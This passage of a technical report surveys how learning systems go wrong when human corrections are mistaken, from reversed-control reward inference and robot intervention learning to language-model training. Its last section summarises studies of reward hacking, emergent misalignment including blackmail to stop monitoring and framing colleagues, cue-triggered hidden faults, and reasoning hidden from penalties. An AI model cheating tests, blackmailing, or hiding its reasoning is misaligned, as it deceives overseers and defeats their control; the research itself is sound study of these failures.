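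Each further press multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. After three presses, the learner assigns a probability of 0.998 to the wrong answer. If the machine then starts going left by itself, the person has even more reason to press the same control again, which adds more false evidence.

The result changes if the learner allows for the possibility that the person has the controls reversed.

| Presses | "Wants left", if the learner rules out a reversed belief | If it gives a reversed belief a 10% chance | If it gives a reversed belief a 50% chance |
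|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.50 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the last column, two explanations fit the presses equally well. Either the person wants left and knows the controls, or they want right and have the controls reversed. More presses rule out every other explanation but don't show which of these two is true. In general, the learner's confidence in the wrong goal can't rise above the probability it initially gave to the person knowing the controls. If it allowed even a 10% chance that the person had them reversed, it can't become nearly certain of the wrong goal, though it still favours it.

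To do better, the learner needs outside information. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the person has the controls backwards, and someone asks the person to move the machine right. If the person presses the control that moves it left, that probability rises to 88%. When the person later presses the same control for a goal of their own, the learner assigns a 79% probability that they want the machine to go right.

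*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that uses tasks with known goals to estimate what people believe about the controls, then uses those beliefs to infer their goals in new tasks. In simulations, a standard method failed to recover the reward when it assumed that people understood the system, but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. In a study of 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained people's actions better than the game's real physics did. The method assumes that beliefs stay the same, so it could go wrong with someone who is still learning the controls.

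The need for outside information extends beyond the two-button case. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both what a person wants and how they choose from their behaviour alone. A method must either assume how people choose or learn it from other data.

A robot can sometimes notice that it has misunderstood a correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that lowers its confidence when none of the goals it considers explains what the person did. For example, a person may push the arm down to keep a cup close to the table when the robot's goals don't include distance from the table. But the reversed presses would not lower the robot's confidence, because "wants left"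 explains them very well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong goal can sometimes fit a correction well enough to hide the problem.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward the system infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the person's real ones and grows as they differ.

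In the worst case, even a tiny divergence between a person's behavior and the model's predictions can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, Hong and colleagues construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for an extra liking for actions within a very narrow range around each recorded one. This bias makes the squared error in the reward more than half the largest possible. The researchers point out that real people are unlikely to have biases that match the recorded data so closely.

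They also prove a more encouraging result. If D is the average divergence over the situations the person meets, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ 2D/c

This requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must bend downward everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. The learner picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. The true reward can fit those actions worse by at most D on average. Because the curve bends, a reward far from the learner's choice would fit worse by more than that, so the true reward must be close to the learner's choice.

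A corollary applies this to people with false beliefs about how a system responds:

D ≤ 2·A·R·Δ/(1 − γ)²

A is the number of possible actions, R is the largest reward, and γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. Δ measures how far the person's beliefs about what happens next are from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2. The limit on the error is therefore lower when those beliefs are more accurate.

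Hong and colleagues tested the theory with simulated people who underestimated how often a move would go astray, cared too little about the future, or misjudged the power of the lander's engines. They also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the real person. As they moved the learner's model of the person closer to this policy, the error in the inferred location of the landing pad shrank. They saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

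### Why a reversal escapes the reassurance

None of those tests included a person who had the direction wrong, but the theorem can be applied to the two controls. Let θ, between −1 and 1, be the value of going right, and −θ the value of going left. The person's true θ is 1. After enough presses of the wrong control, a learner that assumes the person knows the controls will settle on −1, giving a squared error of 4, the largest possible.

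The theorem applies here, but its bound isn't useful. The log-concavity condition holds with c = 0.42 and the divergence D is 1.52, so the squared error is at most 2 × 1.52/0.42 = 7.3, but the squared error can never exceed 4 anyway. The corollary doesn't help either, since a complete reversal gives Δ its maximum value of 2.

Misjudging the strength of the controls is much less harmful than misjudging their direction. If the person knows the direction but thinks the controls are half as strong as they are, the learner settles on θ = 0.5. It underestimates how much the person wants to go right, but it still goes right. The result of Hong and colleagues is therefore a good reason to improve models of people who misjudge strength, but it doesn't show that a learner is safe when people misjudge direction.

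Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that two rewards can be very close even when they rank every course of action in opposite orders. For example, rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for going right are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they prove that a wide class of methods can't guarantee a reasonably accurate reward if the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong.

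Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to outcome A or B. If A is worth +1,000 and B is worth −1,000, the action is worth nothing on average, and a learner can't distinguish this from a case where both outcomes are worth nothing. If the real probabilities are 51% for A and 49% for B, the action is worth 20 on average.

This is a worst case, like the imaginary person with tailor-made biases. It depends on allowing every possible reward, including ones with huge values that cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that engineers might avoid the problem by restricting the rewards the learner considers, as long as the true one is still among them. They also note that an error in β does no comparable harm. In the example with two controls, a wrong β changes how fast the learner becomes confident, but not which goal it favours.

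### When the learner misjudges the person's options

A learner can also infer the opposite of what a person wants even when the person understands the controls perfectly. To interpret a choice, it must know what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like paying more.

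The worst case arises when the person has only bad options but the learner models them as having good ones. Suppose a remote operator can only make a vehicle swerve hard or swerve harder, and chooses to swerve hard. The learner's model of the operator's options includes steering gently and slowing down, but not the harder swerve. The hard swerve is the most violent option in that model, so the learner infers that the operator prefers violent swerves.

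Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by having the wrong list of options. When the best option was missing from the person's list, and each list contained something the other lacked, regret averaged 2.06 and once reached 24.7. When the robot's list included all the person's options plus the missing best one, regret averaged 0.23. Median regret was zero in every category, so the danger comes from occasional very bad inferences.

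Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a person chose from too many options rather than too few. This doesn't solve the problem for a driver who has never considered steering less in a front-wheel skid, because a learner that includes this option will treat it as one the driver rejected.

### When a known mistake helps

A mistake doesn't have to do harm if the learner understands it. If the learner knows that the person has the controls reversed, then after one press it assigns a probability of 0.88 to the person wanting to go right. It would learn just as much from someone who knew the controls.

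Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some mistakes can even reveal more than perfect behaviour. They simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed. A learner that knew how short-sighted these drivers were could infer much more about their preferences.

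A learner that wrongly assumes people are roughly rational can do worse than if it had learned nothing. Chan and colleagues score a learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, so lower is better. In the reversed-controls example, the learner scores 0.69 before any presses, 2.13 after one and 6.0 after three. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that knew the type of mistake did better than one that assumed rough rationality, even if it was wrong about the size of the mistake. The researchers chose the simulated people's biases, so the results don't show how well a learner could identify a real person's mistake.

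*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition for when a model of a person's beliefs is good enough. It calls the model complete if any two rewards that would produce the same feedback also agree about how good the AI's behaviour really is. A known reversal meets this condition, because someone who wants left and someone who wants right will press different controls. The condition may not hold when a supervisor can't see part of the outcome. If they never see whether a robot scratches the floor behind it, their feedback will be the same however much they care about scratches, so the learner can't tell from feedback alone how much they care.

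### Testing a learner with reversed corrections

Designers can test what a system learns from mistaken corrections before training it on corrections from real people. They can train it on a simulated supervisor who is competent in ordinary conditions but pushes the wrong way in one operating regime. They should then measure the outcome in that regime, such as whether a car stays on the road, rather than how well the policy agrees with the supervisor.

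If the system infers goals, the designers should also plot its confidence against the number of corrections. A system whose confidence climbs as it did in the reversal example will look most certain about the goals of the people whose corrections are most consistently wrong. The designers should repeat the test with a supervisor who corrects in the right direction but too strongly, because a system that copes with exaggerated corrections may still fail with reversed ones.

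## Choosing a way to learn from people who may be wrong

A simulated supervisor can show what a system would learn from reversed corrections, but not how often real people make them. Designers should measure that frequency before choosing a learning method, because a method that works well with clumsy corrections may fail badly with reversed ones.

### Replaying each intervention

Designers can find out whether an intervention helped by simulating the same moment twice, starting from the recorded situation at the takeover. In one run the simulator repeats what the person did, and in the other the policy stays in control. The intervention did harm if the run with the person ends worse on a measure the designers chose beforehand, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle.

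Waymo, the driverless-car company, already does much of this. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulates the seconds after a safety driver took over, to see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't. Waymo uses the results to find faults in its software, but the same comparison can show that the driver's correction was the mistake.

Suppose a manufacturer replays 200 interventions and gets these results. The numbers are invented.

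| Speed | Interventions | Did harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 5 | 3% |
| High | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% |

A designer who sees only the 15% average might copy the corrections and accept some noise. But at high speed, most of the copied corrections would be harmful. The average also depends on where people drove. If the cars later spend more time on motorways and 60% of interventions happen at high speed, the harmful share rises to 39%, even though the drivers are no less skilled than before.

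With only 40 interventions at high speed, the true rate of harm at that speed could plausibly be from 47% to 76%, but even 47% is far above 3%. Designers should still decide which conditions to compare before they see the results, because if they split 200 interventions in enough ways, some group will look bad by chance.

The simulator will make mistakes too. If 3% of its results are wrong, those errors alone could explain all five harmful interventions at low speed, but only about one of the 25 at high speed. A bigger worry is that simulators tend to be least accurate in unusual conditions, as with the airline simulators that could not reproduce a full stall.

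The length of the replay also matters. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that a replay in which other road users repeat their recorded movements suits questions about the first second or so after a changed action, because drivers take about that long to react. A longer replay needs simulated road users who respond. Designers can't always use a short replay instead, because if a system has an inverse response, a replay that ends during the initial wrong-way movement will make a harmful interruption look helpful.

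Replays also can't reveal the dangerous moments when nobody stepped in.

### How good real interventions are

The most detailed measurements so far come from a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which eight people supervised a simulated robot over 24 training runs, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps the robot would then need to finish the task by the number it would need after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. People's interventions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for their own demonstrations of the same tasks.

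This ratio magnifies small mistakes near the end of a task. If the best action leaves two steps and the person's action leaves six, the score is 3, but the robot has lost only four steps. The results for whole interventions are easier to interpret. In 83% of them, the robot made slower progress than it would have with the reference policy, and in 30% it lost ground. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

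All eight people already knew how to operate robots remotely, so beginners might do worse. But nobody was in danger, and the robot's controls worked in the usual direction.

It is also hard to predict when people will step in. A model based on stalled progress over the previous nine steps identified 61% of the intervention steps in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the steps the stalled-progress model flagged were real interventions, so stalled progress leaves much of the timing unexplained.

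### Learning from when people step in

A system can avoid copying poor corrections by learning only from the fact that someone stepped in. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right that something has gone wrong, but the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than brake at the last moment.

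RLIF uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The system keeps the person's actions during the takeover as experience but doesn't try to imitate them. Earlier actions that lead to a takeover also get negative values. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, an action that leads to the −1 penalty ten steps later has a value of about −0.90.

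In simulation, this let very poor supervisors train good policies. In the table, a score of 100 equals the performance of a good reference policy. The copying method is the human-gated version of DAgger.

| Task | Supervisor's own skill | Copying | RLIF, well-judged timing | RLIF, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
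| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The simulated supervisors with well-judged timing performed the task poorly themselves, but they usually stepped in when the robot's action scored clearly lower than their own on a separate, better-informed estimate. When Luo and colleagues made that estimate less accurate, the policies got worse. With this method, a real robot supervised by a person learned to insert a peg in every trial after six rounds of practice (about 20 minutes) and to unfold a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

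The researchers also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out a term for learning errors, the shortfall is no larger than

min(shortfall of the person's judgement, shortfall of the person's actions)

This helps if someone who drives badly can still recognise bad driving, but not if the same false belief distorts both their judgement and their actions.

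The timing of people's corrections also depends on how a movement looks. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* analyses 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm place shaped blocks into holes. Knowing whether the arm was moving straight toward its goal helped predict some of the corrections, but including its distance from the goal made most predictions worse. The same researchers had found earlier that people sometimes made unnecessary corrections when the robot seemed more competent.

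The timing of a correction can still help a robot work out what someone wants. When the researchers combined timing with the place and direction of a person's first push, they estimated the person's goal better than from either kind of information alone. This worked only when they left out corrections in the last tenth of the movement. Once a person had let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because people usually let go close to the goal.

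*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 of these corrections to estimate how people value each moment of a robot's movement. Its best methods assume that this value falls step by step before a takeover, or that the corrected path is better than the planned one. A model using the first assumption predicted the time left until a takeover with an average error of about a second. This helps anticipate when people will object, but it doesn't show that their objections are right.

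### Using interventions as hints

Q-OIL, a method Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their data, gives a bonus to the steps in which the person is in control. The bonus encourages the robot to explore similar actions without requiring it to copy them exactly. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL also rewards the robot for completing the task.

A bonus of this kind could teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone will help. Suppose success is worth 1 and each step of help earns 0.05. A takeover lasting 20 steps would then be worth as much as finishing the task. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of an action's value:

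long-run value = reward + γ·(long-run value of the next step)

optimistic value = reward + bonus + γ·(long-run value of the next step)

As before, γ is the weight of the next step. The robot chooses actions by their optimistic value, but neither formula carries the bonus back to earlier steps. An action that leads to a takeover therefore gains no value from the help that follows. In simulation, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate instead, success fell as the bonus grew.

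The robot also imitates the person's actions slightly, which speeds up learning but leaves a small pull toward their mistakes.

In a test with four people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than the other methods, including human-gated copying. RLIF learned neither task in the steps allowed, 8,000 for one and 12,000 for the other. The tasks and the amount of practice differed from those in earlier tests of RLIF, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. But a penalty for each takeover gives the robot little information about what to do instead, which matters when practice is short.

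Q-OIL also did well on real robots. On three tasks with a single arm, including unbuttoning a shirt, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the other methods' rates, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, compared with none for the next-best method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 30%. The pouring result comes from only ten trials per method, and one person supervised the training on the single arm.

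Other recent methods deal with inconsistent corrections. People with different reaction times may step in at different moments in similar situations, so *GAINS* (2026) has the robot learn the range of results an action can lead to, rather than only the average. *BEE* (2026) restricts the policy more where people's corrections agree and gives it more freedom to improve where they vary. This makes sense if people disagree mainly when they are unsure. But drivers who all steer further into the bend in a front-wheel skid agree completely, so *BEE* would hold the policy most tightly to their shared mistake.

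The tests of Q-OIL also don't show whether it can cope with help that is consistently reversed. Its lead was largest with the weakest simulated supervisors, who completed only 42% to 58% of attempts themselves, depending on the task. But those supervisors were partly trained policies that still pushed in a useful direction much of the time, so the results show that Q-OIL copes with clumsy help.

### Carrying out what the person meant

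If people are wrong in a consistent way, a system can estimate their mistake and correct for it. The last section described how Reddy and colleagues estimate people's internal models from tasks with known goals. They also use the estimate to help a person who is in control. The system works out what the person expected their action to do, then finds the action that will actually do it.

In the report's running example, suppose b is −1 but the person believes it is 1. When the error is 10, they push −5 and expect an error of 5. A system that accounts for this belief can push +5 instead, which produces the error of 5 they wanted. Stability control also infers a driver's intentions from the steering wheel, but it uses a fixed model of the car and can't detect whether the driver has a different one in mind.

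The system needs several known tasks to learn what a person believes. With only one, it could explain every action by assuming that the person thinks any button leads straight to the goal. In a simulated grid of 49 squares, estimates of the person's beliefs improved as the number of known tasks increased. They were also much better when the simulated person had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the mix-up varied from square to square. A driver may be right about the steering on dry roads and wrong about it on ice, so the known tasks have to cover each condition separately.

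The method has worked with real people. Twelve people each played 45 games of Lunar Lander with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and without help they often crashed. Help significantly increased their rate of successful landings. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between thrusters 84 times a minute instead of 18.

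Some of the improvement may have come from the assisted lander moving 30% more slowly on average, which probably made it easier to fly. The study did not test assistance that only slowed the lander. The players had also misjudged how strongly the lander would respond, which is a milder mistake than getting the direction wrong.

The researchers used a model estimated from earlier players to help each player. They later checked that each player's own games led to the same model. If people share a misconception, a manufacturer could learn it from a sample of users instead of testing everyone. But the method also needs an accurate model of how the system really responds.

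### The interrupted bicycle

A self-riding bicycle is a hard test for all these methods. Suppose its policy correctly countersteers, first steering left to turn right. A supervisor sees the bicycle heading left, takes over and steers right, which makes it lean left and miss the turn. The supervisor acted in good faith, and the bicycle really was moving the wrong way when they intervened.

A policy that copies this correction learns to start a right turn by steering right. So do methods that assume the corrected path is better than the planned one.

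RLIF ignores the supervisor's steering but penalises the countersteering that came just before it. The bicycle can then avoid penalties by never turning, or by turning so gently that nobody notices the movement to the left.

A measured outcome can rescue the policy, but only if enough turns go ahead. Suppose designers add a reward of 1 for each completed turn and keep the penalty of −1 for each interrupted one. If the supervisor interrupts a share p of the turns, countersteering is worth

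(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

on average, and riding straight on is worth 0. At p = 0.3, the policy learns to turn. At p = 0.7, it learns not to, even though every uninterrupted turn succeeds.

Q-OIL has a better chance because it doesn't penalise countersteering. Suppose the long-run value of countersteering is 0.9 and the value of the supervisor's steering is 0.1. A bonus of 0.1 raises the supervisor's steering to only 0.2, so countersteering still has the higher value. But the policy can learn that countersteering is worth 0.9 only from turns that nobody interrupts. The bonus should also lose influence as the robot improves and people step in less often, but here it doesn't, because this supervisor steps in however well the bicycle rides. The remedy is to let the policy finish some turns, in a simulator or on an empty track, and to reward it for where it ends up.

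The supervisor's mistake is consistent, so the system could try to correct for it by estimating their internal model. If it learns that they expect the bicycle to go wherever the handlebars point, it can interpret "steer right" as "go right" and countersteer for them. However, the published method chooses the action that will produce the *next* state the person expects, and the next state comes too soon for countersteering to have turned the bicycle right.

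The simple inverse response from the section on flight shows the problem if a push of +1 stands for steering a bicycle left, which eventually takes it right. The supervisor steers right and expects the bicycle to move smoothly right without first moving left. After 0.5 time units, they expect it to have moved 0.09 to the right, but steering left by 1 would have moved it 0.21 to the left. To match their expectation at that moment, the system would have to steer right by 0.42, repeating their mistake. After 3 time units, they expect it to have moved 0.80 to the right, and steering left by 1 would have moved it 0.65 to the right. To match this expectation, the system would steer left by 1.23, which is correct. The system must therefore compare expected and real movement at a time after the real response changes sign.

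Designers also have to test the supervisor on known tasks that involve watching and taking over, because that is when the mistake happens. Most people countersteer without knowing it, so someone who rides a bicycle during calibration may appear to understand countersteering perfectly but may still object when they watch another bicycle do it.

### Helping people see what the system is doing

Preventing a supervisor's interruption may be easier than learning correctly from it. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that showed a robot gripper's planned movements for the next 1.5 seconds, updated every half second. If the plan looked wrong, the operator took over before the robot carried it out. The robot then learned to prefer the operator's movements to the rejected plans.

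This raised average success across the tasks from 44.0% to 70.3% for one kind of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another, compared with human-gated copying. But these comparisons changed both the display and the training method. When the researchers kept their own training method and changed only how they collected corrections, the preview led to better results on all four tasks. With copying, the preview improved results on two tasks, made no difference on one and slightly worsened them on the fourth. Each result comes from 25 trials, so a difference of eight percentage points is only two trials.

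Mixing corrections from the two interfaces improved copying on all four tasks, but it reduced the success rate of the researchers' own method to between 0% and 20%. Designers should therefore retest a method before combining corrections that people made with different displays.

A preview might have reassured the bicycle's supervisor, but only if it showed the bicycle's path as well as the planned handlebar movement, and continued past the initial movement to the left. A shorter preview would give the supervisor a reason to object even earlier. Even with a preview, the training method of Jiang and colleagues assumes that the person's correction is better than the plan they rejected.

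A robot can also teach people how it responds. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 people learning to control a robot arm with hand gestures, and used the recordings to model how their beliefs changed with experience. The robot then chose movements to correct a new person's beliefs while changing their commands as little as possible. In tests with ten other people, the arm was biased in one direction, and the teaching robot exaggerated this bias at first to make it easier to notice. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones than when they learned alone. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers measured people's commands because they could not observe their beliefs directly.

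The same technique can change what people want. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, a robot that knew how people learn also steered them toward a different goal, even though it hadn't been instructed to teach them anything. The simulated robot knew which goal was better, but a real one may not. Designers who use this approach should check that the robot changes only what people believe about its responses, and tell people that the robot is doing this.

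Explanation is a more open way to resolve such differences. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a framework for reconciling a user's beliefs with those of an assistive robot. The robot keeps a record of what each action requires and should achieve, so it can give specific explanations. The experiments with reversed controls showed that a person who has to react within a second may still act on the old belief, so explanations are best suited to slow tasks or before a person takes control.

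### Matching the method to the failure

Once the replays are complete, designers can treat each regime differently. In the invented example, they could use the low-speed corrections with a method that tolerates some noise. At high speed, it is better to keep the 15 interventions that helped than to throw out all 40, and to fill the gap left by the 25 harmful ones with simulation that rewards measured outcomes. The harmful interventions are still worth storing, because they show where people don't understand or trust the system.

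| How corrections fail | What to try | What it needs | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Estimate the person's internal model, as Reddy and colleagues do, and carry out what they meant | Tasks with known goals in that regime, and an accurate model of the system | The person's beliefs change, or the system compares results too soon |
| Right direction, but clumsy or too large | Use corrections as hints, as in Q-OIL | A reliable measure of success | People keep stepping in when the system is working well |
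| Right judgement, but too late to correct well | Penalise what led to the takeover, as Luo and colleagues do, or show people the plan earlier | Takeovers that reliably follow bad behaviour | People object to sound actions that look wrong |
| Old habits in a new regime | Label corrections by regime, replay them and keep those that helped | A simulator that is accurate in the new regime | The person adapts, so early corrections no longer represent them |
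| Misleading display, or judging too soon | Measure the real outcome after the full response, and show people a long enough preview | A separate measurement of what matters, and some uninterrupted runs | The replay or preview ends during the initial wrong-way movement |

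## Correcting language models: fixes that work against their aim

People correct language models mainly through further training, so a rating or a rewritten answer can change the model's replies to everyone, including on subjects the person making the correction never considered. In several experiments, the obvious correction improved what people were measuring but made the model worse in other ways.

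### How people correct a language model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers usually train a language model. They start with a model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on good answers from people or other models. A person who edits a poor answer adds to this data. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with scores for the model's answers as the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes three sources of these scores: human feedback, feedback from another AI model, and automatic checkers for tasks such as mathematics and coding.

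Developers can also change the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The change takes effect at once and leaves the model itself unchanged. When developers notice a particular fault, they may train the model on examples of better behaviour.

All these methods depend on the developers' expectations about what the AI will learn. Developers who reward an answer expect more answers like it, but the model may learn a much broader lesson, or one that applies only in certain situations.

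### Telling a model not to cheat

Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program may make the program exit before the tests run, so that the test system records no failures. An obvious correction is to tell the model not to cheat, but if cheating still earns the reward, training encourages what the instruction forbids.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a late 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to behave badly elsewhere, reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". Telling the models not to cheat delayed the cheating but made the broader misconduct worse.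 When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in these tasks, the models still cheated, but the misconduct didn't spread.

A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for forbidden cheating also reinforces ignoring instructions. If the prompt allows cheating, the same reward is consistent with doing what people ask. As with reward inference, what the model learns depends on which explanations fit the evidence.

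Jose and Stastny repeated part of the study with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. They averaged ten measures of misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1. Two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. The other eight came from conversations in which another AI model probed for bad behaviour.

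In five training runs without permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models with permission cheated just as much by the end, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This is good evidence that permission can help. It is weaker evidence about the effect of prohibition, because the main comparison was between runs with and without permission.

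A replication by the UK AI Security Institute had more mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) told four open models how the cheats worked and asked them not to cheat. All four learned to cheat in most settings, but their wider misconduct varied greatly. One model framed a colleague in 27% of trials, while the largest model hardly changed. The researchers also compared six prompts on a smaller model, with one training run each. Giving permission to cheat had no clear benefit, and blackmail and framing were most frequent with prompts that allowed or encouraged cheating.

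Forbidding a fault doesn't always make it worse. If developers know that a test rewards cheating, they should repair the test. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained on a repaired version didn't learn to cheat and showed little misconduct. Giving models permission to cheat is more useful when developers suspect a test has loopholes that they can't find or don't have the resources to close.

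### Asking for the fault during training

Two papers from October 2025 turned this idea into a method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Both papers tested the method with imitation learning.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, which normally causes broad misconduct, known as emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples suppressed the general malice it described, preventing most of that misconduct, but the models still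 wrote insecure code.

In the other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on programs that passed one visible test and failed on other inputs. They tried four instructions that asked for such programs, and with two of them the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It probably learned useful skills from the bad examples, such as writing valid code, without learning to cheat by default.

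Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training data less surprising. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives probability p to the one in the training data. Standard imitation training pushes the model toward that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the data contains a bad answer and an instruction raises its probability from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. There is then less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

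Two results support this. Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and afterwards "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the fault before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much better at stopping a model from agreeing with wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

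Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may arise because a model can tie everything it learns to a fixed phrase in the training data, as Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. The behaviour then disappears when the phrase is absent, whatever the phrase meant. In some of their seven set-ups, irrelevant prompts also suppressed what the model had learned, and a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed wanted behaviour along with the fault. Using thousands of different wordings restored much of the wanted behaviour, but often the fault too. They could not determine how much of the published benefit this explains.

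### Faults that return with a cue

If a model learns to associate a fault with a prompt, a similar prompt may bring the fault back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that had learned to identify as Hitler when questions came in a particular format. Without inoculation, it gave his name in 31% of answers to such questions. Inoculation, which meant training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the inoculated models identified as Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters." An operator who adds a rule against a fault could therefore trigger it.

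The danger seems smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment on wrong answers to trivia questions, training this way cut the rate of misaligned replies under the original instruction from about 22% to 12%, and similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered any misaligned replies. But the benefit was not reliable across models.

Training on good examples can hide a fault in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for a code-like format. When they trained a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful answers, the rate with the code-like format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. The later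 training helped, but testing with only standard questions would have missed most of what remained. Developers should also test a corrected model with prompts that resemble the bad training data.

Asking the model what it has learned isn't enough. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The models then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once they had learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than every cheating model that hadn't seen the documents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with another form of early training, for models that later learn to give risky advice. This training reduced misalignment on unfamiliar questions from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation prompting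 did, but it was less effective than inoculation prompting on questions like those in the training data.

Penalising a model for undesirable visible reasoning can also hide the reasoning without stopping the behaviour.

### Approval from people who can't check the work

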